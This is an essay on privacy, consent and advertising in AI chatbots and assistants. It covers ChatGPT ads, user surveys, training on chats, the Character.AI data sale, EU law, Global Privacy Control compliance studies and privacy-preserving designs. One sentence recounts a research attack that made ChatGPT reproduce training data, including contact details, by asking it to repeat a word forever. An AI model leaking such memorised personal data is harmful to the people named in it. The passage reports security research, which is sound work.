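OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches advertisements to the subject of a conversation, the person's past chats and their earlier responses to advertisements. Someone looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a grocery delivery service. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out that Microsoft's Copilot carried advertisements before ChatGPT did. By late August OpenAI had announced that it would extend advertising in ChatGPT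 to 31 European countries.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can turn off personalisation without losing any functions, and they then get advertisements based on the current conversation. Users on the Free plan can also remove advertisements altogether, but they then get fewer messages and lose access to some tools, such as image generation. Users on the paid Go plan don't have this second option, so they have to move down to Free or buy a more expensive subscription.

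This is a better offer than Meta's first subscription in Europe, because OpenAI charges for removing advertisements but not for refusing personalisation. People who can't pay to remove advertisements can accept lower usage limits instead, though this may be hard for a student who relies on the free version for schoolwork.

Europeans have more protection by default. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under OpenAI's August 2026 policy for the EU, the company needs a person's consent for personalised advertising but relies on legitimate interests for generic advertisements. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a screen that asks people to opt in before personalisation begins. According to OpenAI's help page, personalised advertisements were not available in Europe at first.

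OpenAI promises that advertisers never see people's chats and that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The second promise matters because, as Velez and colleagues found, a chatbot that slants its answers to people's questions can shift their attitudes. Users have no easy way to check whether OpenAI keeps this promise. OpenAI also doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health or politics. To do this, it has to identify which conversations cover those topics, so the exclusion limits how OpenAI uses sensitive information but doesn't stop it from analysing that information.

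Advertisers also send data to OpenAI. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) mentions the OpenAI Pixel, one of several tools for connecting advertisements with what people do afterwards. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), advertisers may give the company information about purchases people make from them. Meta collects similar off-site data. A user who checks only whether OpenAI sells their chats would miss these data transfers.

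Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who can't sleep. An assistant with no advertising income would look for the cause, while one that carries advertisements also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic thinks even clearly separated advertisements would tempt a company to keep people talking for longer. It has an obvious interest in this argument, since it earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. Anthropic left itself room to revisit the decision, but the promise still stood as of the July 2026 policy update in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

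### What people tell chatbots

Chats with an AI service can be more revealing than searches. A search for HIV medication suggests that someone may have the virus or know someone who does, but in a chat the same person may explain how they caught it. King and colleagues use a similar example to make this point. People describe their circumstances to get a better answer, and they may also upload a contract, a photograph or a voice recording.

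Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these users, 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts. Yet 47 percent had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35 percent their finances and 13 percent legal questions. On average, participants doubted that their conversations would stay private.

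The two findings are compatible, though they look like another case of the privacy paradox. Someone can think a conversation is sensitive and still need help with a tax bill. A patient also tells a doctor sensitive things without wanting the doctor to use them for advertising.

The survey included an experiment in which each participant read 30 short scenarios about someone using the participant's ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how worrying each one was. The scenarios varied at random in seven details, including who received the data, in which country, for what purpose, and whether the user had consented. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings. There was no detectable difference between hospitals and technology companies as recipients, or between research and advertising as purposes.

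If that result holds more widely, a good cause, such as better AI, isn't enough to win people over when companies use their data without asking. But participants may have paid less attention to the purpose because each scenario contained so much else. Tran and colleagues also suggest that people may have objected to nearly all sharing, in which case the purpose would have made little difference.

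Participants were also unwilling, on average, to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or device in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. The offer was hypothetical, so they lost nothing by refusing it. People offered a real assistant that handles their email may decide differently.

### Memory and agents

The usual distinction between data a service needs and data its provider merely wants is harder to draw for AI assistants, because a company can truthfully describe more data as necessary when it wants its assistant to do more. A chatbot with memory, which recalls facts from earlier conversations, can't work without keeping those facts. An agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can't book a dentist's appointment around someone's meetings unless it can read their calendar.

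OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers files, recordings, data from services the user connects, browsing data from the company's Atlas browser and, if the user wishes, the contacts on their phone. Much of this, such as an address book or an inbox, also contains data about other people who have not agreed to its collection.

Still, a company doesn't need to train on data just because its assistant needs to read it. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services, such as Google Drive, from training unless the user copies it into the conversation. This is evidence that a company can give an agent wide access for a task without using the data for other purposes. Using memory to choose advertisements is also a separate decision, and OpenAI has a separate switch for it.

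Refusing an AI service's terms becomes harder as people come to rely on its functions. Someone who has used an assistant for two years may have taught it about their family, work and writing style. OpenAI lets people export their data, but a rival's assistant may not be able to make much use of the file.

### Withdrawing after training

Consent to training is harder to withdraw than consent to a mailing list, where the company can delete the address. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model so that it predicts text better. One conversation may change very many of these numbers by a tiny amount, and no part of the model contains that conversation alone.

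Deleting a conversation can keep it out of future training, but does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in later training. OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30days, unless it has already separated them from the person's account for training. To be certain of removing a conversation's influence from a model, the company would have to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do whenever one person changes their mind. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, but it is difficult to prove that these methods remove all of its influence.

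How much this matters depends on what the model keeps. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that models learn general patterns and don't store text like a database. That is mostly accurate, but models do memorise some passages. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat one word forever. Those passages came from the web, where popular text appears many times. A model is much less likely to repeat word for word a remark that someone made once in a chat, particularly if the company removed names first.

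One conversation probably poses little practical risk to most users. Their consent is still a problem, because they agree as casually as they accept cookies but can't undo the agreement.

Authorities have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. King and colleagues count three FTC cases in which companies had to destroy both personal data and the algorithms they had built with it. None of these cases involved a large chatbot developer, and a regulator would probably hesitate to destroy a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

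### When someone else buys the chats

OpenAI's policies allow it to transfer personal data, along with its other assets, to a successor in a merger or bankruptcy. Users who trust a company with private conversations may not trust its next owner. Such clauses are common. United States bankruptcy law puts extra conditions on selling customers' data if the company had promised not to transfer it, but a company can avoid those conditions by reserving the right to transfer data in its policy.

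Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Many people used it for companionship, so their chats were probably unusually intimate. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), state officials objected to the sale of these conversations.

In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI announced that the service would continue and that user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

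A reasonable argument for moving the data is that users who have talked to a character for years may want to keep the character, and would lose it if the company destroyed everything. But people who stopped using the service have no such interest, and an adult who signed up in 2023 could not have known who would own the conversations in 2027. The buyer could ask each person before taking over their chats. If the purchase is profitable only when the buyer keeps the data of people who don't reply, then the buyer is partly paying for the old conversations.

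### Training without consent in Europe

European law doesn't necessarily require companies to ask users before training on their chats. In its policy for Europe, OpenAI relies on its contract with the user to process and answer a message, but on legitimate interests to train on it. If a person asks about mattresses, the company can therefore use the same question under several legal bases: the contract to reply, legitimate interests to improve its models or choose a generic advertisement, and consent to personalise advertising later.

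The company has to show that it needs the data for a lawful aim and weigh its interest against people's rights. People can object, but if they do nothing, the company goes ahead. Because the company isn't claiming that people consented, it no longer matters whether they consented freely. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that AI developers can use legitimate interest as a legal basis if they pass this test.

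The Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, applied the test to Meta in May 2025. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked it to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. People could prevent the use by objecting or by making their posts private. The court also found that Meta was not combining people's data in the way the Digital Markets Act forbids, because it was not linking information about the same person from different services.

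The Cologne ruling came in urgent proceedings, so the court gave only a preliminary assessment. It also concerned public posts, whereas people who write to a chatbot have more reason to expect that nobody else will use their conversations. In 2023 the Court of Justice rejected legitimate interests as a legal basis for Meta's personalised advertising, partly because users could not reasonably expect that use of their data. Developers can answer that training doesn't build a profile of anyone, and that they tell people about the training and let them refuse. Both points have some force, but few people read such notices, and the Cologne ruling doesn't settle whether legitimate interests can justify training on private chats.

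In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and running AI, unless another law requires consent or people's rights outweigh the company's interest. The proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would also give people an unconditional right to object. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

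Companies already use this basis and the authorities already accept it in principle, so the proposal would change less than its critics and supporters sometimes suggest. The unconditional right to object would improve on the present rule, which lets a company continue despite an objection if it has compelling reasons. But the proposal would also make it harder to argue that training on chats should require an opt-in.

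### Is training on chats behavioural surplus?

Zuboff told the Spanish newspaper *El País* in December 2025 that AI continues surveillance capitalism. Much of what AI developers do fits the first step in her account, in which a company claims human experience as free raw material. They took text from the web, including personal information, without asking the people who wrote it, and they treat conversations as material for the next model.

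Zuboff's definition of behavioural surplus fits less well, because it covers only data beyond what a company needs to improve its service, and developers say they want the chats for that improvement. Anthropic expects them to make Claude better at coding and reasoning, and to help its safety systems catch harmful conversations without flagging harmless ones. OpenAI wants its models to learn from real problems. Microsoft told users that more varied conversations would help Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. These reasons are believable, because invented test questions can't show everything people ask or where a model fails them.

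By Zuboff's standard, then, training on chats looks more like Google's early use of search logs, which she doesn't object to. She could answer that Google's users got better results from the same service, while chats help to build a new product that the company sells to others. A programmer's coding sessions may help to train a model that competes with the programmer for work. This difference is real, but it stretches the definition, and Google also sold advertisers access to the audience that its better results had attracted.

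Zuboff would have a stronger argument about who benefits and who contributes. Businesses get models trained on consumers' chats, while their own chats are excluded from training by default. If model improvement were simply a shared benefit in return for a shared contribution, AI companies would have reason to apply the same default to everyone.

The developers' argument also doesn't show that they need to train on the chats of everyone who fails to object. Anthropic built several generations of Claude when the consumer chats it used came mainly from people who had opted in. It presumably expected to benefit from using more chats, and perhaps it feared falling behind rivals that already did so. But since it has offered a competitive chatbot on opt-in terms, it can't easily claim that the service depends on an opt-out.

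Advertising is a much clearer case of behavioural surplus. When Meta uses a chat about hiking to choose an advertisement for boots, that use isn't necessary for the assistant to answer. OpenAI selects advertisements partly by their expected outcomes, which means predicting how people will respond, and businesses pay for the result. This is close to what Zuboff described at Google, except that people now type out what they want and why.

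Whether AI continues surveillance capitalism therefore depends on how a company earns its money. A company that funds its chatbot through subscriptions can take data on doubtful terms without selling predictions about anyone, and Morozov's simpler theory that companies compete for an advantage adequately explains its behaviour. Zuboff's stronger objection to such a company would be that it should have asked users for their consent. Tran and colleagues' participants seem to agree, since consent affected their judgements while the purpose of the data use had no detectable effect.

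## Which rules and designs could make refusal possible?

Asking for consent does little good if people can't refuse and still use the product. Reformers disagree about what prevents them from refusing. Some think people don't know what they are accepting, and others think they have no alternative to the product. Viljoen worries more about people who were never asked for consent, like Ben in her tattoo example. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

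### Asking separately

A company that stops bundling consent provides its service using only the data the service needs, and asks separately about each additional use. People who refuse keep every function that works without the extra data. European and Indian law already come close to requiring this. Unbundling gives people an alternative they lacked, because the company has to run the product without the extra data use. It does less to help people understand what they are agreeing to, since they can answer every question without understanding any of them.

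*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) would count agreement to an AI feature as genuine only if there is proof that the person understood the important terms. For example, a company might quiz people on who will receive their data and treat a wrong answer as a refusal. The company would need the quiz only for data uses that its service can do without. If people hated the quiz even more than they already hate cookie notices, the company could drop those uses.

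Kochar and colleagues also want AI training to be opt-in, so that a developer could not use people's data to train, improve or evaluate its models without their explicit agreement. That would be a big change, since King and colleagues found that some developers did not even offer an opt-out. Developers can object that few people change a default, so they would lose most of their chats, and that the people who opted in might not be representative. For example, a model that learned mostly from programmers' chats would learn little about what pensioners ask. A developer could instead pay a representative group of users to take part, as survey companies do. This would cost more than taking the chats for free, but the developer would then bear the cost of getting its own training data.

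An opt-in does not protect the people users write about. For example, someone who agrees to let a company train AI on her writing may have described her sister's illness in it.

### Letting the browser refuse

Separate questions add to the number of decisions people have to make, which Solove thinks is already far too high. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that lets a person refuse once for every website. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining opt-out signal*, describes how the refusal travels:

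1. The person turns on the setting.
2. The browser adds a short line, "Sec-GPC: 1", to its requests, and lets programs on a web page read the same setting.
3. The website translates the refusal into a code that advertising companies use. In the current version, a field called "SaleOptOut" contains 1 if the person has opted out and 2 if they have not.
4. When the website auctions its advertising space, the code goes to the bidders, who should then stop using the person's past behaviour to choose an advertisement.

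Companies whose programs run on the page can read the setting directly. Bidders in the auction usually can't, because they deal with the exchange, not the browser. They depend on the website to translate the refusal correctly.

An earlier signal, Do Not Track, was just as simple, but no law required websites to obey it. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the advertising industry objected when Microsoft turned it on by default in Internet Explorer, arguing that the signal then expressed Microsoft's preference and not the user's. The same reasoning would count against every website that tracks people by default.

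California gave people a legal right to refuse the sale of their data, and campaigners and browser makers then designed Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser signal that exercises it. Businesses there have had to honour the signal since January 2021, and Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon have since introduced similar requirements. A California business that relies on the signal instead of posting opt-out links may not charge people for using it, give them worse service or answer with a pop-up, so they can refuse the sale of their data without the usual penalty.

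Until now, people often had to install GPC themselves. Mahoney (2026), in *California’s Opt Me Out Act*, explains that AB 566 will require every browser to include such a setting from 1 January 2027. The governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024. Browser makers are not liable if a website ignores the signal, according to IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*.

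The law allows an inconvenient design. *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control* (Heer, 2026) reports that a test version of Apple's browser puts the setting under "Advanced", away from Apple's own privacy features. *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (The Markup, 2025) expected the law to help people across the country. But Google will probably show its switch in Chrome only where the law requires it, according to *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required* (Cubbins, 2026).

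GPC also covers only the sale and sharing of data, so it doesn't affect advertising that a social network bases on its own data. And the signal can't reach data brokers whose websites a person never visits. For those brokers, California opened a website in January 2026 where residents can use a single request to ask hundreds of them to delete their data.

### How often companies obey the signal

*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked 11,708 websites. Among those that appeared to sell or share data and had at least one standard way of recording an opt-out, the proportion that recorded the refusal everywhere they should have was 44 percent in December 2023 and 45 percent in April 2024.

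*One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) reports on visits from California to 7,896 popular websites in late 2025. Of the websites that used the newer advertising code, 47 percent changed it to an opt-out when Global Privacy Control (GPC) was on. An earlier study found 15 percent in April 2024. Websites seem to be improving, though the two studies used different samples.

Recording a refusal is only useful if someone acts on it. Aziz and Wilson tested GPC and two other ways of opting out by counting tracking pixels, invisible images that notify another company of a visit to a website. Depending on the method, between 57 and 64 percent of websites loaded fewer pixels after the opt-out, but only 5 to 7 percent stopped loading them altogether. With GPC on, the advertising company 3Lift received an opt-out code in 45 percent of the requests it got, and Criteo in only 6 percent. Opting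 out through a website's own consent tool passed on more refusals than GPC did, although GPC is meant to replace those tools.

Some of this may be lawful, because a website can keep sending data to a company whose contract bars that company from using the data for its own purposes. Outsiders can't see those contracts. But about 69 percent of the advertising companies whose programs ran on the pages never checked any of the three standard places where a refusal could appear, and it seems unlikely that they all had such contracts.

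The privacy company webXray made a stronger accusation after auditing Californian web traffic in March 2026. The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that, by webXray's count, Google failed to honour the GPC signal 86 percent of the time, Meta 69 percent and Microsoft 50 percent. All three companies disputed this. Google said it honours opt-outs that advertisers and publishers pass on, Meta said GPC restricts the sharing of data and not its collection, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. They have a point, because setting a cookie doesn't prove that anyone sold the data. But if Google and Meta rely on websites to act on the signal, and about half of websites don't, many refusals will have no effect.

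California fined Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026 for ignoring GPC. Some evidence suggests that enforcement reduces tracking. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study of 525 popular websites, each visited from ten places. Visits from the EU produced about half as many connections to trackers as visits from elsewhere, and most of the reduction was in places where regulators bring cases.

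### Europe's missing signal

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal contained a similar rule. Its Article 88b would require websites, except those of news publishers, to accept a refusal or an agreement that a browser sends automatically. Zimmeck and colleagues think GPC could already express some refusals under European law. It could not replace every cookie notice, because EU law also requires consent for many cookies unrelated to selling data. A rival design, Advanced Data Protection Control, also lets people agree to particular purposes or companies, so someone could support one newspaper and refuse everyone else.

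A reasonable objection to Article 88b is that it would give a few browser makers control over how the choice appears to people, and two of them, Google and Apple, sell advertising. The dispute over the wording of Apple's tracking prompt suggests the danger is real. Lawmakers could reduce it by prescribing the wording and requiring equally prominent buttons for accepting and refusing.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the article from its draft in June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes this to intensive lobbying. In September, 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked the EU to restore the article, calling it the only measure in the package that would simplify anything for ordinary people (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*).

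*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the position the Council agreed on 21 October contains no duty for browsers. The position would also confirm that developers can train AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The European Parliament expects to decide its own position in February 2027, so the duty could still return. For now, the Council offers a smaller improvement, under which websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Someone who regularly visits 100 websites and refuses on all of them could still face about 300 notices a year.

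### Software that reads the policy

A program could also read each policy and respond according to its user's instructions. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, a web standard from 2002, was designed to make this possible. Websites would describe their data practices in a machine-readable format, and browsers would compare those descriptions with their users' preferences. Zimmeck and colleagues report that websites found the format complicated and that few browsers supported it properly.

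Language models have largely removed that obstacle because they can read ordinary policies. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the documents for 30 AI products and categorize the privacy controls in them. Two runs produced largely the same categories, but people also checked every page.

The companies' omissions were a bigger problem. The companies stated whether a setting was on or off by default for only 40 percent of the settings, so readers could not learn the other defaults from the documents.

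An agent that reads privacy policies can tell people much of what they don't know about them, but if a policy is take-it-or-leave-it, the agent can only advise them to leave. Agents might help indirectly, because a company can't distinguish resigned users from contented ones but would notice if a million agents objected to the same clause. An agent also has to know what its user considers private, and its maker will have a data policy too. Kochar and colleagues would let an agent carry out its user's preferences but not decide them, which seems wise as long as the makers of agents also sell advertising.

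### Keeping data away from the company

People have less to refuse if a product sends less data to its maker. For example, a phone that runs a small AI model itself can summarise a message without sending it to the company. This protects people who don't read policies, people who have no alternative product, and whoever wrote the message. The main objection is that a phone can't run the most capable models.

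Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests that are too difficult for the phone. If someone asks when their mother's flight lands, the phone selects the data the request needs, perhaps three emails. It checks that a server is running software Apple has published in a public log, then encrypts the emails so that only servers it has checked can read them. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it harder to single out one person's requests. The server answers and deletes the emails. Apple designed the server so that its own staff can't see the emails while it processes them. Google announced a similar system in November 2025.

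Outsiders can check much more of Apple's system than of a promise in a privacy policy. Apple lets researchers examine the server software and has offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Users still have to trust Apple's chips and the software on the phone that does the checking. The protection also ends when the assistant passes a question to another company's chatbot, because that company's terms then apply. Companies that sell advertising based on people's requests would have less reason to build such a system than Apple, which earns most of its money from devices and can do without seeing the requests.

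Processing data on the device doesn't rule out advertising either. A phone could analyze its owner's email and select advertisements without sending the results to anyone. This would satisfy people who object to a company having their data, but not people who object to advertising based on their private messages.

A simpler design would be to store no chats. Kochar and colleagues found that companies often keep "temporary" chats longer than people might expect. Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days. Companies say they need some records to detect misuse. This is a serious reason, since a person planning a crime would also choose the temporary mode. But the variation in these periods suggests that some companies could delete chats sooner.

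Differential privacy lets a company learn about a group while learning very little about any one member. Suppose the company wants to know how many of 10,000 users have asked a chatbot about debt. Each user's phone secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the phone sends the true answer. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The second toss produces about 2,500 yeses by chance. If the company receives 3,100, the other 600 came from the roughly 5,000 phones that sent the true answer, so about 12 percent of users have asked about debt. The company can't tell whether a particular "yes" is true or came from the second toss. The formal definition requires every possible result to be almost as likely with one person's data as without it, and a number called epsilon sets how much difference is allowed. Apple has used a version of differential privacy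 to learn which requests for custom emoji are popular. Differential privacy doesn't solve the problem of data externalities, because the company can still use what it learns about the group to make guesses about someone who never took part.

### Rules that apply whatever people click

Companies might not adopt these designs voluntarily, but a law can limit data use without relying on consent. Under the data minimisation rule in Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, a business may collect only the personal data reasonably necessary to provide or maintain a product that the person has requested. It may collect sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, only if strictly necessary, and may not sell it even if the person agrees.

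This helps people who never read a policy and people who have no alternative. A map application can't demand a user's address book, so users don't have to decide whether to share it, and the people listed in it benefit too. There is little evidence yet of how well the law works, because it began to apply to companies' data processing only in April 2026.

The main difficulty is deciding what data use a product needs. Facebook once argued that personalised advertising was part of its service, and a company in Maryland could make a similar argument. Kochar and colleagues point out that companies tend to describe their purposes broadly, with phrases such as "improving services", and would instead judge necessity by the task the user has set. This test works well for "book me a hotel in Lyon", but less well for a social network, where people often have no particular task in mind.

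Minimisation also overrides the wishes of people who would happily give up more data for a free service. Maryland's law partly answers this objection because it lets adults opt out of targeted advertising, which they would not need to do if the law banned it altogether. The courts will have to decide how much targeted advertising the law allows.

Lawmakers can also ban particular uses. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show children advertisements based on profiling, or to show anyone advertisements targeted using sensitive data such as their religion or health. A ban on uses is the best protection for people like Ben, because it applies no matter whose data the company started with. But lawmakers have to think of each harmful use. Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* reports that at a Harvard forum in 2024, Beeban Kidron, a British peer who campaigns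 for children's rights online, called for bolder laws and warned that separate laws for separate harms create a "hierarchy of harm". A general rule of minimisation would address some of her concern, because it covers uses that nobody has thought to ban.

### Duties of loyalty

Zuboff answered Varian by arguing that doctors and lawyers owe their clients duties that Google did not owe its users. The law professor Jack Balkin proposes giving such duties to companies, which he calls "information fiduciaries", after the legal term for someone who must act in another person's interest. In 2016, he and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map application, which should not send a driver past a pancake restaurant just because the restaurant paid for it. Richards and Hartzog want a broader duty of loyalty that would bar companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the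 interests of the people who trust them.

A duty of loyalty doesn't depend on what people know, and it protects those who can't leave. But in 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that it would conflict with the way these companies earn money and with the duties their directors already owe to shareholders. A social network earns more if its users stay longer and see more advertisements, whereas a doctor isn't paid for distracting patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make dominant companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from their market power.

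Balkin replied that shareholders have no right to profits from breaking the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. That resolves the conflict between duties to shareholders and duties to users, but not the worry that a duty of loyalty is vague. A judge deciding whether personalised advertising is disloyal would have to settle much the same dispute that divides Zuboff and Varian. Calling companies fiduciaries changes little by itself, since India's data protection act calls them "data fiduciaries" without imposing a general duty of loyalty.

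Loyalty to users also does nothing for people who aren't users. The tattoo website could be loyal to Adam, who approved of what the company did with his pictures.

### Bargaining together

People who refuse one at a time have little influence on a large company. In a data trust, which Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019, members would transfer their legal rights over data to a trustee. The trustee would negotiate with companies and have a duty to act for the members. Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different aims, so that people could choose one that supports medical research or one that refuses nearly all uses of their data.

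A trustee could protect members from the loss described in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. In the example with two similar people, each sold their data for about 0.55 but lost privacy worth 1.19 once both had sold. A trustee acting for both would ask for at least 1.19 each. The information is worth only about 0.60 per person to the company, so it would not buy, and both people would keep their privacy.

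Collective bargaining therefore deals with some effects on other people, as long as those people are members. It could also help with ignorance, because the trustee can employ someone to read the policies. But a dominant company could refuse to negotiate, and a trust with a few thousand members could do little about it. A law could require companies to deal with trustees, much as California already lets people appoint an agent to send their privacy requests. Such trusts have hardly been tried with consumers. Pilots that Britain's Open Data Institute reported on in 2019 dealt with matters such as food waste and the illegal wildlife trade.

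### Abolition

Zuboff would stop companies from taking the data in the first place. Her proposals to outlaw markets in predictions and to let people decide whether their experience becomes data would deal with all three problems. Nobody would have to understand the trade or find an alternative to it, and it would no longer use other people's data. At the Harvard forum, she argued that AI would not serve the public as long as a few companies controlled the market, and she called for new institutions and laws. At the same event, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, put more faith in keeping markets open so that people have a choice.

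No country has tried to abolish the sale of behavioural predictions, and such a ban would be difficult to define. Credit scores and fraud warnings are both predictions of behaviour that companies sell, and banning them would hurt borrowers and shoppers. Zuboff could reply that lawmakers can distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable uses, since countries ban the sale of organs but allow people to donate them. They can, but a law that permitted fraud detection, medical research and perhaps credit scores would look a lot like strict data minimisation with a ban on behavioural advertising. A legislature could pass those two rules without accepting Zuboff's theory.

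### An assistant that reads email

An AI assistant that searches someone's email, drafts replies and books trips has to read their messages, so the user can't refuse that and keep the product. Users could in principle refuse almost every other use of their data, but existing AI products often don't let them. In the audit by Kochar and colleagues, 14 of 29 products let people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising. Only 6 of 30 let them keep the company's staff and contractors from reading their data.

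Kochar and colleagues also built eight working examples of assistants that respect refusals. In one, a user asks for help with an email to her manager about a raise. She deletes a sentence about the cost of medical treatment and pauses for 42 seconds over the salary. Without any privacy settings, the assistant keeps the draft, a record of her editing and its guesses about her. When the settings are on, it keeps none of these, and she gets the same polished email. In another example, an update adds a tool for sending email and one for tracking behaviour, and both stay off until the user approves them. The researchers wrote this software themselves, so it shows that the designs are possible but not that a company would find them profitable.

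If lawmakers combined minimisation and opt-in with these designs, a user could refuse the following:

| What the company might do | Can the user refuse and keep the assistant? | What makes the refusal work |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages the task needs | No, but the company's staff need not see them | Processing on the phone or in a system like Apple's |
| Read the rest of the inbox | Yes, though the assistant may miss something | Access limited to the task |
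| Keep messages and drafts afterwards | Yes, but the user may have to explain things again | Deletion when the task ends |
| Train models on the messages | Yes, with no loss of function | Opt-in |
| Use the messages to choose advertisements | Yes, with no loss of function | Minimisation, or a separate opt-in |
| Pass details to other companies | Yes, unless a booking requires it | A refusal attached to every request |
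| Send messages or buy things without asking | Yes, but the user has to approve each one | A setting that requires approval |

GPC would help with only one row of this table, passing details to other companies, and even there it would cover only sale and sharing. It also currently reaches only the first company. If the assistant asks a travel agent's system to book a room, and that system contacts a hotel's, the travel agent's system has to pass on the refusal with the guest's name. Kochar and colleagues did this by adding the refusal to each message between the systems, but the common standards for such messages have no field for it. The other systems also have to honour the refusal. In another example from Kochar and colleagues, publishers that did so stopped keeping records, but the AI provider's own log hardly changed.

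The user can check some of these refusals only if the assistant runs on their own device. With a cloud service, they have to trust the company or the researchers who inspect it. Tran and colleagues' participants didn't want to give a chatbot access to their email, but nobody offered them an assistant with limits like these.

The company also needs to fund the assistant. It could charge every user the same fee or show advertisements unrelated to their email. Charging only those who refused would recreate the consent-or-pay model.

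The people who wrote the emails can't change the assistant's settings. A friend who sent the user three pages about his divorce never accepted the assistant's terms and may not know that it exists. Deleting the emails after each task protects him, as does a ban on using the inbox for training or advertising, but only if the user can't waive these rules. An opt-in would let the user give the company the friend's email along with the rest of the inbox.
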